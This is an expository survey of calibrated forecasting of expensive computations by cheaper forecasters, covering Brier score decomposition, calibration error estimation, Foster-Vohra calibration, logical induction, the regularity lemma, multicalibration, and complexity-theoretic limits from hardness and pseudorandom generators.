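# Calibrated forecasting of expensive computations by cheaper models

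## The question and how a forecast is scored

Calibrated forecasting of expensive computations means using a model or algorithm, the forecaster, to put probabilities on the output of a target computation that takes much more compute, without running the target. The target may be a long program, a climate simulation, the training of a neural network, or a large AI model answering a question. People want such forecasts because they can't run the target every time. An engineer with ten thousand candidate designs, for example, may have enough computing time to simulate only fifty. A forecaster's probabilities can match the observed frequencies perfectly and still give no information about the case at hand, so calibration and informativeness need separate measures.

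### Uncertainty about an answer that is already fixed

Nobody had computed the trillionth decimal digit of pi until late 2002, when Yasumasa Kanada's team at the University of Tokyo and Hitachi computed more than 1.24 trillion decimals in roughly 600 hours on a 64-node supercomputer. *Some Background on Kanada's Recent Pi Calculation* (Bailey, 2003) gives the ten decimals ending at position one trillion as 6680122702, so the trillionth digit is 2, which is even. That was already true in 2001, but for someone without a supercomputer then, 50% was the sensible probability that the digit was even.

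The 50% forecast was also calibrated. The digit counts in MathWorld's *Pi Digits* add up to 500,000,922,020 even digits among the first trillion decimals, so a forecaster that gave each digit a 50% chance of being even would have matched the true frequency to within a millionth. (This is based on counting, as nobody has proved that the digits of pi are equally common in the long run.) But because the forecast is the same for every digit, it carries no information about the trillionth.

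This state is called logical uncertainty. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) defines it as uncertainty about logical sentences whose truth values nobody has yet calculated. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), from the same group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes it from ordinary uncertainty using the example of a computer running a known program. An observer may be unsure of the output because an unseen coin toss set the input, in which case only looking at the coin will help. Or the observer may know the input but not have done the reasoning, as when the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. The observer can then find the answer by thinking longer, without any new observation of the world.

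Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about a digit of pi. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Any provable fact about pi follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of that sum. Similarly, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that a coherent distribution must give probability one to the output of any computation that terminates. Forecasting computations therefore requires relaxing some of the standard rules, and logical induction is one proposal for doing so.

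For a single question, the best forecaster is a one-line program that prints the right answer, which takes almost no compute. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, concludes that uncertainty about a computation only makes sense over a whole set of inputs. The weighting of those inputs also matters. If the worst case determines the score, always forecasting 1/2 is optimal unless the forecaster can solve the problem exactly. MacFie instead proposes averaging over a stated distribution of inputs, which reflects the cases that come up in practice. Good scores on one distribution then don't guarantee good scores on another.

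### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens in a fraction p of the cases to which it gives probability p. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) write this condition as E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), where X is the case, f(X) is the stated probability, and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. For example, if a calibrated diagnostic system gives each patient in a group a 70% chance of a disease, about 70% of them should have it. A forecaster can meet the condition without distinguishing between cases, as in the pi example, by giving every case a probability equal to the event's overall frequency.

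Resolution measures how much the event's frequency differs between groups of cases that received different probabilities. A forecaster that always gives the base rate, the event's overall frequency, has zero resolution.

The Brier score, from a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier, reflects both. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters worsen their expected score if they state anything other than their best estimate, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains.

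Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, with slight changes, a forecaster gives probability pₖ to nₖ of N cases. The event happens in a fraction oₖ of those cases and in a fraction ō of all cases. Then:

- Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty
- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − pₖ)²
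- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Despite its name, the "reliability" term measures miscalibration, so zero is best. The uncertainty term depends only on the cases. Vieira (2026) gives a short derivation in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*. Within a group of cases that all received probability p, the mean squared error equals the variance of the outcomes plus the squared gap between p and the group's frequency. Averaging the squared gap over the groups gives the reliability term. The average variance within groups equals the total variance (uncertainty) minus the variance between groups (resolution).

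Siegert also explains reliability and resolution by considering what happens when each stated probability is replaced with the frequency observed in its group. Reliability is the resulting drop in the Brier score, and resolution is how much lower the new score is than the score from always forecasting the base rate. Anyone with a good record of past outcomes can therefore correct miscalibration by relabelling forecasts in this way, but no relabelling can add resolution, which has to come from information about the individual computation.

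Suppose 500 out of 1,000 programs crash. Forecaster A gives every program a 50% chance of crashing. Forecaster B gives half of them a 90% chance and the other half 10%, and 90% of its forecasts are on the correct side of 50%. Forecaster C divides the programs the same way as B but gives 99% and 1%. B's error is 0.1 for 90% of the programs and 0.9 for the other 10%, so its score, the average squared error, is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

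| Forecaster | Probabilities | Reliability term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| C | 99% or 1% | 0.0081 | 0.16 | 0.0981 |

A and B are both calibrated, but only B is informative. C separates the programs as well as B does, but its probabilities imply one mistake in a hundred and it makes ten. This overconfidence barely affects the Brier score. The logarithmic score, which is the average of −ln of the probability given to what happened, is 0.33 for B and 0.47 for C. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) lists both scores as strictly proper, so the choice between them is partly a choice about how heavily to penalize overconfidence. A user who would act on 99% but not on 90% should probably penalize it more than the Brier score does.

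Resolution does not depend on whether forecasts point in the right direction. If B swapped its labels, giving 10% where it had given 90%, its resolution would stay at 0.16 while its Brier score rose to 0.73. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme example of a classifier that is always wrong and has the highest possible resolution. A user who noticed the reversal could still use such forecasts by flipping them. Forecasts used as stated beat the base rate only when resolution exceeds the reliability term.

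The base rate can also be too weak a baseline. Siegert scored forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using a counterpart of the Brier score for numerical outcomes. Resolution was 0.079 kelvin when measured against the long-run distribution of temperatures, but only 0.043 kelvin against a simple rule that extrapolates from the previous summer. The simple rule could therefore have supplied nearly half of the apparent skill. For forecasts of whether a program will crash, the equivalent baseline might be a rule that only counts lines of code.

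### Expected calibration error and deferral

Many machine-learning studies instead report expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency. ECE is 0 for both A and B and 0.09 for C, so it cannot show whether A or B is the more useful forecaster. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) notes that ECE is not a proper scoring rule.

Calibration is also hard to estimate because most forecasters rarely give the same probability twice. Researchers therefore group forecasts into bins, say from 80% to 90%, and compare each bin's average probability with how often the events happened. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that opposite errors inside a bin can cancel. For example, if a bin holds equal numbers of forecasts at 82% and 88%, and the events happen 92% and 78% of the time respectively, the bin's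 measured error is zero even though every forecast is off by ten points.

Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that no estimator of squared ECE is reliable without assumptions about the cases. If the forecaster can output every probability in some interval around c, the worst-case bias is at least c(1 − c)/2, or 0.125 at c = 0.5, and more data does not shrink it. Their measure sorts the cases by stated probability and compares neighbours. On average it never overstates the error, but it can understate it when the error changes sharply between nearby probabilities. A low ECE from a few hundred cases is therefore weak evidence of good calibration, and weaker still if the number of bins is not reported.

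When a forecaster's confidence is low, its user can defer, either by running the target computation or by asking a stronger model. Deferral only works if confidence varies across cases. B is 90% confident about every program, so any confidence threshold keeps all of its forecasts or none. Suppose another forecaster, D, gives 100% or 0% to 800 of the programs, always correctly, and 50% to the other 200. D is also calibrated, and with coin flips on those 200 it is right about 90% of the time, like B. A user who runs only those 200 programs and accepts D's other forecasts gets every answer right.

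Recalibration cannot turn B into D. *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) explains that a strictly monotone recalibration keeps the confidence scores in the same order, so accepting a fixed share of cases still selects the same ones. In one test, similar to the crash example, seven code models classified C and C++ functions as having no defect, wrong output, a timeout or a runtime error. For one confidence measure on the model CodeBERT, recalibration cut ECE from 72.13% to 0.10%, but the measure remained a poor guide to deferral. Rathnasuriya and Yang scored deferral by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of cases rejected, where higher is better. Across the models, the recalibrated measure scored 0.772 to 0.843, while stronger measures scored 0.915 to 0.928.

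### Three different targets

A claim that one model "predicts" another that uses much more compute can mean different things. It can mean predicting the exact output for one input, such as what a program will print when given a particular file. It can also mean predicting the average output over many inputs, such as the share of files on which the program crashes. Sampling is a strong alternative to forecasting this average. It means running the target, the computation being predicted, on random inputs and averaging the results. If a program's crash rate is near 50%, a hundred runs estimate it with a standard error of five percentage points, and ten thousand runs with half a point, however complicated the program is.

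The remaining target is whether an output will be correct by an outside standard, for example whether a language model will solve a given math problem. Rathnasuriya and Yang use this target when they define calibration as agreement between a model's confidence and how often its predictions are right.

Success at one of these does not imply success at the others. The average parity of pi's digits is known to within a millionth, but a forecaster with little compute can't predict the parity of any particular remote digit better than chance. A forecaster may have good grounds to predict that a model will get a problem wrong 95% of the time, but no idea which wrong answer will appear. It might also reproduce a model's habitual mistakes word for word without any sign that they are mistakes.

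### The cost test

The statistician Leonard Savage noticed early that, under the theory of personal probability, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi ought to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking (1988), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, asks whether the theory can allow for the effort of thinking without paradox. MacFie's answer is to treat accuracy and computation as a trade-off, set a limit on computation, and look for the best forecaster within it.

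To save compute, a forecast and its share of the training must together use less compute than one run of the target. If one forecast uses c, training uses K, the forecaster serves N cases and one run of the target uses T, the condition is c + K/N < T. Training often consists largely of running the target, so a surrogate (a fast model fitted to a simulation's inputs and outputs) that needed 500 runs for fitting saves nothing until it has replaced more than 500 others. If the forecaster defers a fraction d of cases to the target, the condition becomes c + K/N + dT < T. Forecaster D defers a fifth of its cases, so each forecast and its share of the training must use less than 80% of the compute for one run.

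T should be the amount of computation needed by the most efficient known method of getting the answer, so it can change when someone finds a better method. In 1996, Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe found a way to compute hexadecimal (base-16) digits of pi without computing the digits before them. Kanada's team used it to check 20 such digits just past position one trillion, which took 21 hours. When the target is an average, the forecast should be compared with the computation needed to reach the same accuracy by sampling.

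Forecaster A would meet almost any limit on computation but is useless, while running the target gives perfect resolution but by definition uses too much computation. How much resolution a calibrated forecaster can achieve between those extremes is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one. Theorems can cover every computation in a class, including pseudorandom ones whose outputs no fast test can distinguish from coin flips, but many hold only asymptotically and give no figure for a particular program. Algorithms tested against exact answers do give figures, but only on problems small enough to solve exactly. Controlled experiments with language models show how well a general-purpose forecaster can predict results from code or a research plan, on a mix of cases that the experimenters chose. Surrogates in scientific use have to save more computation than their training required,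 usually within a narrow family of inputs. Forecasts fixed in advance and scored after the event leave the least room for hindsight, but there are few of them. Studies of models predicting other models are most relevant to a weaker overseer who must anticipate a stronger system, although a forecaster and a target with similar training may share blind spots that such a study would not reveal.

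## Theorems on calibrated forecasts within a cheap forecaster's reach

A forecaster that is allowed to randomise can stay calibrated on any sequence of events, even one chosen to defeat it, without any knowledge of the events. Calibration alone is therefore a weak guarantee. Stronger guarantees are possible if they only have to hold against a limited set of betting strategies or tests. For example, a forecaster can give probabilities on which no fast betting strategy makes unlimited profits, or probabilities in which no test from a chosen set of low-compute tests finds a large bias. For some of these guarantees, the compute the forecaster needs does not depend on how much compute the target takes.

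### Calibration against an adversary

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for a series of yes-or-no events, using a rule with no randomness. An adversary who knows the rule can make each event happen exactly when its stated probability is below one half. Events given 30% then always happen and events given 70% never do, so every forecast is off by at least 50 points. Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, define the calibration error over T forecasts as Σₚ |mₚ − p·nₚ|, where nₚ is the number of times the forecaster said p and mₚ is how many of those events happened. Against this adversary, the error is at least T/2, however large T is.

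The statistician Philip Dawid gave this example in 1985. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) makes a similar argument in which the chance of rain is a function of the forecast but never equals it. Dawid had shown in 1982 that a coherent Bayesian forecaster must be certain in advance of being calibrated in the long run. Oakes's example means that, for any prior, this certainty is misplaced on some weather patterns.

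The adversary's sequence is also easy to compute. A program can run the forecaster, read its forecast and output whichever outcome was given the lower probability. So every deterministic forecaster is always wrong on some sequence that takes only slightly more compute to generate than the forecasts themselves. Another forecaster with a little more compute could predict that sequence perfectly.

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who randomises can bring stated probabilities and observed frequencies arbitrarily close together, whatever the data. This holds even against an adversary who knows the method and the whole history, provided the adversary fixes each outcome before seeing the random draw.

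A simplified version of the method divides the range from 0 to 100% into bins and records how often the event happened after a forecast in each bin. If some bin is unused, or its observed frequency lies inside it, the forecaster uses that bin. Otherwise, every bin's observed frequency is above or below its range. The lowest bin's frequency can't be too low and the highest bin's can't be too high, so there must be a bin whose frequency is too high directly below one whose frequency is too low. The forecaster picks one of these two at random. If the event happens, the lower bin's record gets worse if that bin was picked, and the upper bin's record improves if that one was picked. If the event doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. With the right probabilities, the expected harm and improvement cancel for either outcome.

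Foster and Vohra's method keeps the total error over T forecasts to the order of T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that averages about one percentage point per forecast after a million forecasts. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) lowered the exponent to about 0.663. The exponent can't fall below 0.54389, a lower bound that *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) cites from earlier work.

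The method requires no knowledge of the target, so someone who has never seen a computer program could use it to give calibrated forecasts of which programs will crash. More elaborate tests don't necessarily expose this ignorance. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* proves that a forecaster can simultaneously pass every calibration test that a Turing machine can compute, although the forecasting scheme is not computable.

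A forecaster that has some information about the outcomes can use the same kind of record-keeping to fix its calibration. Foster and Hart (2023) call this "calibeating". The simplest version replaces each of an existing forecaster's probabilities with the frequency observed when that probability was given, as in Siegert's account of reliability, but uses only the outcomes so far. For any sequence of outcomes, the resulting Brier score is in the long run at least as good as the original forecaster's score with the miscalibration term removed. In the crash example, Forecaster C's 99% forecasts would move towards 90%.

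### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

Foster and Vohra's result does not cover forecasts that people act on. Suppose a job crashes 10% of the time with extra memory and 80% of the time without it, and an engineer adds the memory whenever the forecast probability of a crash is at least 50%. Forecasts below 50% then lead to an 80% crash rate and all others to a 10% rate, so no forecast is right. Randomising the forecast doesn't help, because the engineer responds to the number drawn. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* makes the same point about an adversary who sees each day's forecast before choosing the outcome.

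The sudden change at 50% causes the problem. If the engineer instead adds memory gradually, so that the crash rate is 80% minus 0.6 times the forecast, then a forecast of 50% produces a crash rate of 50%. Whenever the outcome's probability depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast is correct, because the graph of a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself must meet the diagonal. There may be more than one correct forecast. If warnings of a bank's failure make depositors withdraw their money, either 5% or 90% might be a correct forecast. Calibration then can't decide between them, and the forecaster partly determines the outcome by choosing one.

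### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical induction for a forecaster that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about what a program will output. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a probability of 60% means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 60 cents. A slow theorem prover adds proved sentences to a list each day, and the forecaster should assign good prices to sentences before the prover reaches them.

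The traders in this market are programs that choose their orders for day n in time polynomial in n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter paper by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), roughly defines a trader as exploiting the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The possible values are those under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with what the prover has shown so far. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that none of these traders exploits.

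Many properties follow from this condition, usually because a trader could profit from a market without the property. For example, the price of each sentence must converge. If it kept swinging between 40% and 60%, a trader could keep profiting by buying near 40% and selling near 60%.

Logical inductors can also assign high probabilities to provable sentences before proofs are found. Suppose a program takes 2^(2^n) steps on input n and always outputs an even number. A trader can quickly write down the sentence "the output on input n is even", even though running the program is infeasible. If all these sentences are provable, the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach 100%. Otherwise a trader could keep buying shares at, say, 90 cents and collect a dollar for each once its sentence is proved. The trader must limit how many shares it holds that haven't yet paid out, since they count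 as possible losses, but it can wait as long as necessary for the proofs.

When a sequence has no pattern that traders can use, prices approach the base rate. If the digits of pi are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" tends to 10%. Formally, if true sentences occur with frequency p in every subsequence, or weighted average, that traders could pick out using the market's prices, then the price on day n of the nth sentence tends to p. Such prices have no resolution, like the 50% forecasts for the parity of pi's digits.

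The calibration theorem applies to sentences that the market priced within a given range, say 60% to 70%. If the fraction of them that are true converges, it converges to a value between 60% and 70%. If it never converges, it keeps returning to that range or arbitrarily close to it, but it can spend long stretches elsewhere, because answers may arrive very late and neither the traders nor the market can learn from mistakes until they do. If the questions are spaced so that the answer to each can be computed before the next one comes up, a stronger theorem shows that the average bias goes to zero.

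In logical induction, Dawid's example becomes a sentence about its own price: "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 50%." The sentence is true at a price of 40% and false at 60%. A logical inductor's price for such sentences converges to 50%. A trader's orders must vary continuously with the price, so it cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50%. Whether the sentence is true then depends on price differences too small for any trader to profit from. This limit on traders serves the same purpose as Foster and Vohra's random draws.

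Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that each day adds more traders, caps their losses and combines them into a single trader. It then searches by brute force for prices at which the combined trader can't make a significant profit. Continuity guarantees that such prices exist.

The guarantees concern only the long run. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so the criterion allows absurd prices for the first billion days. No computable formula gives, for every sentence, how long to wait until its price is close to its limit. With such a formula, a program could tell provable sentences from refutable ones by waiting that long and reading the price, which is impossible for any consistent theory with enough arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It shows that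 good forecasts of much longer computations are possible in principle, but it gives no usable probability for a particular program today.

Vanessa Kosoy's optimal polynomial-time estimators, developed with Alexander Appel, are defined by comparing squared errors directly, without a market. An estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time estimator has an expected squared error lower by more than an amount that vanishes as the problems grow. Since relabelling forecasts usually takes little compute, an optimal estimator can't have much miscalibration that relabelling would remove, and it must have about as much resolution as any polynomial-time forecaster can achieve. But this guarantee, too, holds only in the limit. Some of the existence proofs also give the estimator a short advice string for each problem size, with no practical way to find it.

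### The regularity lemma

A lemma by Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, published in 2009, does give explicit numbers. Let g(x) be the target's output on input x, say 1 if program x crashes and 0 if it doesn't. Choose a distribution of inputs and a set of cheap tests. Each test f gives every input a number between −1 and 1, and the set includes the negative of each test. The forecaster h is then built as follows:

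1. Start with h(x) = 1/2 for every input.
2. Look for a test with E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))] > ε, which means that the forecasts are biased in a way the test can detect.
3. If there is one, add εf(x) to h(x), cut the result off at 0 and 1, and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Before the cut-off, one correction lowers the expected squared error by

E[(g − h)²] − E[(g − h − εf)²] = 2εE[f(g − h)] − ε²E[f²] > 2ε² − ε² = ε².

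The cut-off can only bring h closer to g, since g is also between 0 and 1. The squared error starts at 1/4 or less and can't go below zero, so the procedure stops after at most 1/(4ε²) corrections. With ε = 0.1 that is 25. (Trevisan and colleagues work on a scale from −1 to 1, which makes their bound 1/ε².)

The final forecaster runs at most 25 tests and adds up the results. If each test takes a second, a forecast takes less than half a minute, whether the target takes a year or a million years. Finding the biases when building the forecaster, however, requires some of the target's outputs.

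Suppose ε is 0.1, half of all programs are long, and 80% of the long ones crash. The test equals 1 for long programs and 0 for short ones. The forecaster initially gives long programs a 50% chance of crashing, so its bias on this test is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15. This is above ε, so the forecaster raises its probability for long programs to 60%. The remaining bias is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1, which is no longer above ε, so the test requires no further change even though the forecast is still 20 percentage points too low. Forecasts for a group with less than a tenth of the cases could be off by any amount without violating the guarantee. Protecting small groups requires a much smaller ε, and the number of corrections grows as 1/ε².

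The user may also learn very little from the forecasts. If no test can distinguish the target's outputs from coin flips, the procedure stops immediately and forecasts 50% for every input. Trevisan and colleagues stress that h need not agree with g on many inputs. For a yes-or-no target, they show that h's average absolute error is at most about twice that of any test used as a predictor, plus a margin of order ε. So if one of the tests could predict crashes with an average error of 5%, the forecaster's average error would be at most about 10% plus the margin.

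The guarantee covers only tests that need less computation than the forecaster. Trevisan and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in general. For any size limit, there is a target on which every forecaster within the limit fails a test that is only moderately larger. In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) nevertheless construct forecasters that pass polynomially larger tests. They do this by letting the size limit depend on the target, while keeping it below a ceiling common to all targets.

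### Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

The lemma makes the forecasts right on average within each large enough group that the tests pick out. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) notes that the algorithmic fairness literature calls this property multiaccuracy. Multiaccuracy does not imply calibration. If every member of a group has a 50% chance, a forecaster could give half of them 90% and the other half 10%, and the average forecast for the group would still be right.

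Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 programs a 70% chance of crashing and 70 of them crash, including 45 of the 50 written in C and 25 of the 50 written in Python. The forecaster is calibrated overall, but its forecast should be 90% for C and 50% for Python. Recalibrating each language separately would fix this case. But Okoroafor (2026) points out in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that with thousands of overlapping groups, correcting the forecasts for one group can miscalibrate them for another.

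*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which introduced multicalibration, shows that for any target, a multicalibrated forecaster need be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups, if the groups are large. The proof resembles that of the regularity lemma, except that a test may also take the forecast as input, so it can select, for example, the C programs given a forecast of 70%.

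*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) expresses the idea as a problem of telling real outcomes from simulated ones. A test receives a random input i with either its real outcome or a coin flip that comes up 1 with the forecast probability p̃(i). A forecaster satisfies outcome indistinguishability if, for every test in a given class, the probability that the test outputs 1 differs by at most ε between the two cases. When the test also receives the forecast, this is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, for closely related sets of tests and groups. If each test is a circuit of size s, some forecaster of size about s/ε² satisfies the definition.

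The bound on the forecaster's size is much larger when a test may also query the forecaster on other inputs. In the construction by Dwork and colleagues, each correction then produces a new forecaster that contains copies of the current one. With ε = 0.1, their argument allows up to 33 corrections. If a test makes two such queries, the bound grows about fivefold per correction, to more than 10²³ times the size of a test. The bound still doesn't depend on the target, but few targets take so much computation that a forecaster of that size would take less.

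A better construction probably can't avoid this. Dwork and colleagues consider counting cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all linked to each other. The number of cliques of size k that contain a given point equals the number of cliques of size k − 1 among its neighbours. A fast test can therefore check a forecaster's answers for size 10 by querying it about size 9, check those answers by querying it about size 8, and so on. To pass all the tests, the forecaster has to count the large cliques, at least on most inputs. If counting cliques is as hard as researchers believe, that takes nearly as much compute as the target, so no forecaster with much less compute can satisfy every fast auditor who can query it. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk-prediction software should be able to query it and not just see its past predictions.

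All of these theorems become harder to use when the output isn't yes or no. An output of ℓ bits has L = 2^ℓ possible values. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) explains that the complexity of multicalibration necessarily grows exponentially in L, whereas the regularity lemma, which gives a weaker guarantee, has complexity polynomial in L. Even for a ten-bit output L is 1,024, so multicalibration over all possible values is infeasible in general. Forecasting the answer to one yes-or-no question about the output avoids the problem.

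### How many runs of the target these guarantees need

To find a bias, the forecaster's builder needs labelled cases, which are inputs paired with the target's outputs. For a deterministic program, each label requires one run of the target. Dwork and colleagues show that on the order of log|A|/ε⁴ labels are enough, where |A| is the number of tests. With a million tests and ε = 0.1, that is about 140,000 runs, ignoring constant factors. The number of tests has little effect on this total because each labelled case helps to check all of them. Accuracy has a much larger effect, since halving ε multiplies the number of runs by 16. All of these runs count as training in the cost test.

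More recent work reduces the requirement. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures error as the largest ECE within any group. It shows that about 1/ε³ labelled cases are necessary and sufficient, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Plain calibration needs only about 1/ε², because the forecaster can estimate the base rate and always forecast it. For an error of 0.01, multicalibration therefore needs roughly a million cases and plain calibration roughly 10,000. In the hard examples behind the lower bound, the groups require the forecaster to learn the event's probability at roughly 1/ε separate inputs, and each probability takes about 1/ε² cases to estimate.

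These figures assume that the builder can check every group one by one. That is impossible for large classes, such as all small decision trees, so the builder has to rely on a learning algorithm that searches the class for the best-fitting test. With such an algorithm, Okoroafor's method needs about d/ε³ cases, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class is. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 cases before constants and logarithms, compared with about 11,000 for a builder with unlimited computing power. Okoroafor also proves that, when d is at least about 1/ε, no method that depends on such a learning algorithm can do substantially better.

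Checking someone else's forecaster can be harder than building one. For some classes of tests, Okoroafor shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can closely estimate a given forecaster's multicalibration error, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. This holds even for classes in which a learning algorithm can quickly find the best-fitting test. An auditor can instead use the same kind of algorithm to efficiently estimate the swap error, a stricter measure that lets the test vary with the forecast value. If the swap error is small, the forecaster is multicalibrated, but a forecaster with a large swap error may or may not be.

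## Theorems on computations that cheap forecasters cannot resolve

Anyone who knows the base rate can give calibrated forecasts using almost no compute. But for some computations, resolution (telling apart cases with different outcomes) takes about as much compute as running the target. Complexity theory has several results on when this happens. Most of them concern exact outputs, and summaries of the same computation are often still easy to forecast.

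### Worst-case and average-case hardness

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that computers can solve more problems with more time. For any reasonable time limit f(n) on inputs of length n, there is a yes-or-no problem that a program can solve in time of order f(n) log f(n), but that no program can solve in time growing more slowly than f(n).

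The proof resembles Dawid's adversary argument. The hard target takes a program's code as input, runs the program on that code until the time limit, and outputs the opposite of the program's answer. Any program that finishes within the limit is therefore wrong about what the target outputs when given that program's code.

So no fast forecaster is right about every input to such a target. But the proof only guarantees errors on peculiar inputs, such as the forecaster's own code, which a user may never meet. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, distinguish worst-case hardness from average-case hardness. If a problem is hard in the worst case, every efficient algorithm makes infinitely many mistakes, but these may be so rare that a random input almost never causes one. A limit on a forecaster's resolution in ordinary use requires average-case hardness, which means that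 every efficient algorithm fails on a noticeable share of inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

Problems that are only mildly hard on average can be combined into questions that are almost coin flips for efficient forecasters. Suppose a forecaster answers each of k unrelated yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, and must say whether the number of yeses is odd. If it predicts each answer separately, it is right with probability 1/2 + (0.8)^k/2, which is about 55% for ten questions and 50.6% for twenty. Yao's XOR lemma shows that, for hard problems, no efficient method can do much better than this. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe Ryan O'Donnell's generalisation to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. If every efficient algorithm errs on even a small but noticeable share of inputs to some NP problem,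 then there is another NP problem on which every efficient algorithm errs almost half the time.

These results have little bearing on the problems that people want to forecast. Bogdanov and Trevisan give the example of random 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a random list of conditions on three variables each. At the time of their survey, researchers believed that this problem was hard for lists of some lengths, but they had no hardness result to support this.

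### Pseudorandom outputs

Blum and Micali (1984), in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, use a coin toss to show how unpredictability depends on compute. Once the coin is in the air, the laws of motion fix how it will land, but a person with a pocket calculator still wins only half their bets because the coin lands before the calculation starts. Someone with a camera and a very powerful computer might win 51%.

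A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed, say 128 bits, into a longer sequence that looks like coin flips to every efficient observer. Under the definition in *Pseudorandomness* (Goldreich, 2000), every polynomial-time test must output 1 almost equally often on the generator's sequences and on true coin flips. The difference must shrink faster than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p, where n is the seed length.

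In the next-bit test, a forecaster knows a pseudorandom generator's code and the first i bits of its output, but not the seed, and guesses the next bit. The generator passes if no polynomial-time forecaster is right noticeably more than half the time. Andrew Yao proved that any generator that passes this test also passes every other polynomial-time test.

Suppose a test outputs 1 for 60% of a generator's 1,000-bit sequences but for only 50% of coin-flip sequences. Replacing the generator's bits with coin flips one at a time, starting from the end, lowers how often the test outputs 1 by ten percentage points in total, so at least one of the 1,000 replacements lowers it by 0.01 points or more. A forecaster can use the test to guess the bit at that position. It tries a random value, fills in the later positions with coin flips and runs the test. The forecaster keeps the value if the test outputs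 1 and switches it otherwise. It is right at least 50.01% of the time, a small advantage but more than a pseudorandom generator allows once the seed is long enough.

The next bit is nevertheless fixed. After a few hundred bits, usually only one seed fits what the forecaster has seen, and a search through all 2^128 seeds would find it. If that search is the target computation, no polynomial-time forecaster can predict its result noticeably better than chance.

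The limit also applies to forecasters that state probabilities. Let f be the stated probability that the next bit is 1, and let 1/2 + δ be the success rate of someone who guesses 1 with probability f. Expanding the squared error gives

Brier score = 1/4 − δ + E[(f − 1/2)²].

If δ is at most one in a million, the score can't fall below 0.249999, and any forecast other than 50% increases the last term. Always forecasting 50% therefore scores within a millionth of the best available forecast, and it is calibrated. The regularity lemma's procedure also stops immediately in this case.

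*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) contains a similar result for the logarithmic score. On n bits of a generator's output, a polynomial-time model has an average loss of at least n − 2 − nε bits, where ε bounds how well efficient tests can distinguish the output from random bits. If ε is negligible, the model's average loss on 1,000 bits is at most about two bits lower than if it predicted each bit as a fair coin flip. A forecaster with unlimited compute could describe the whole sequence by its 128-bit seed.

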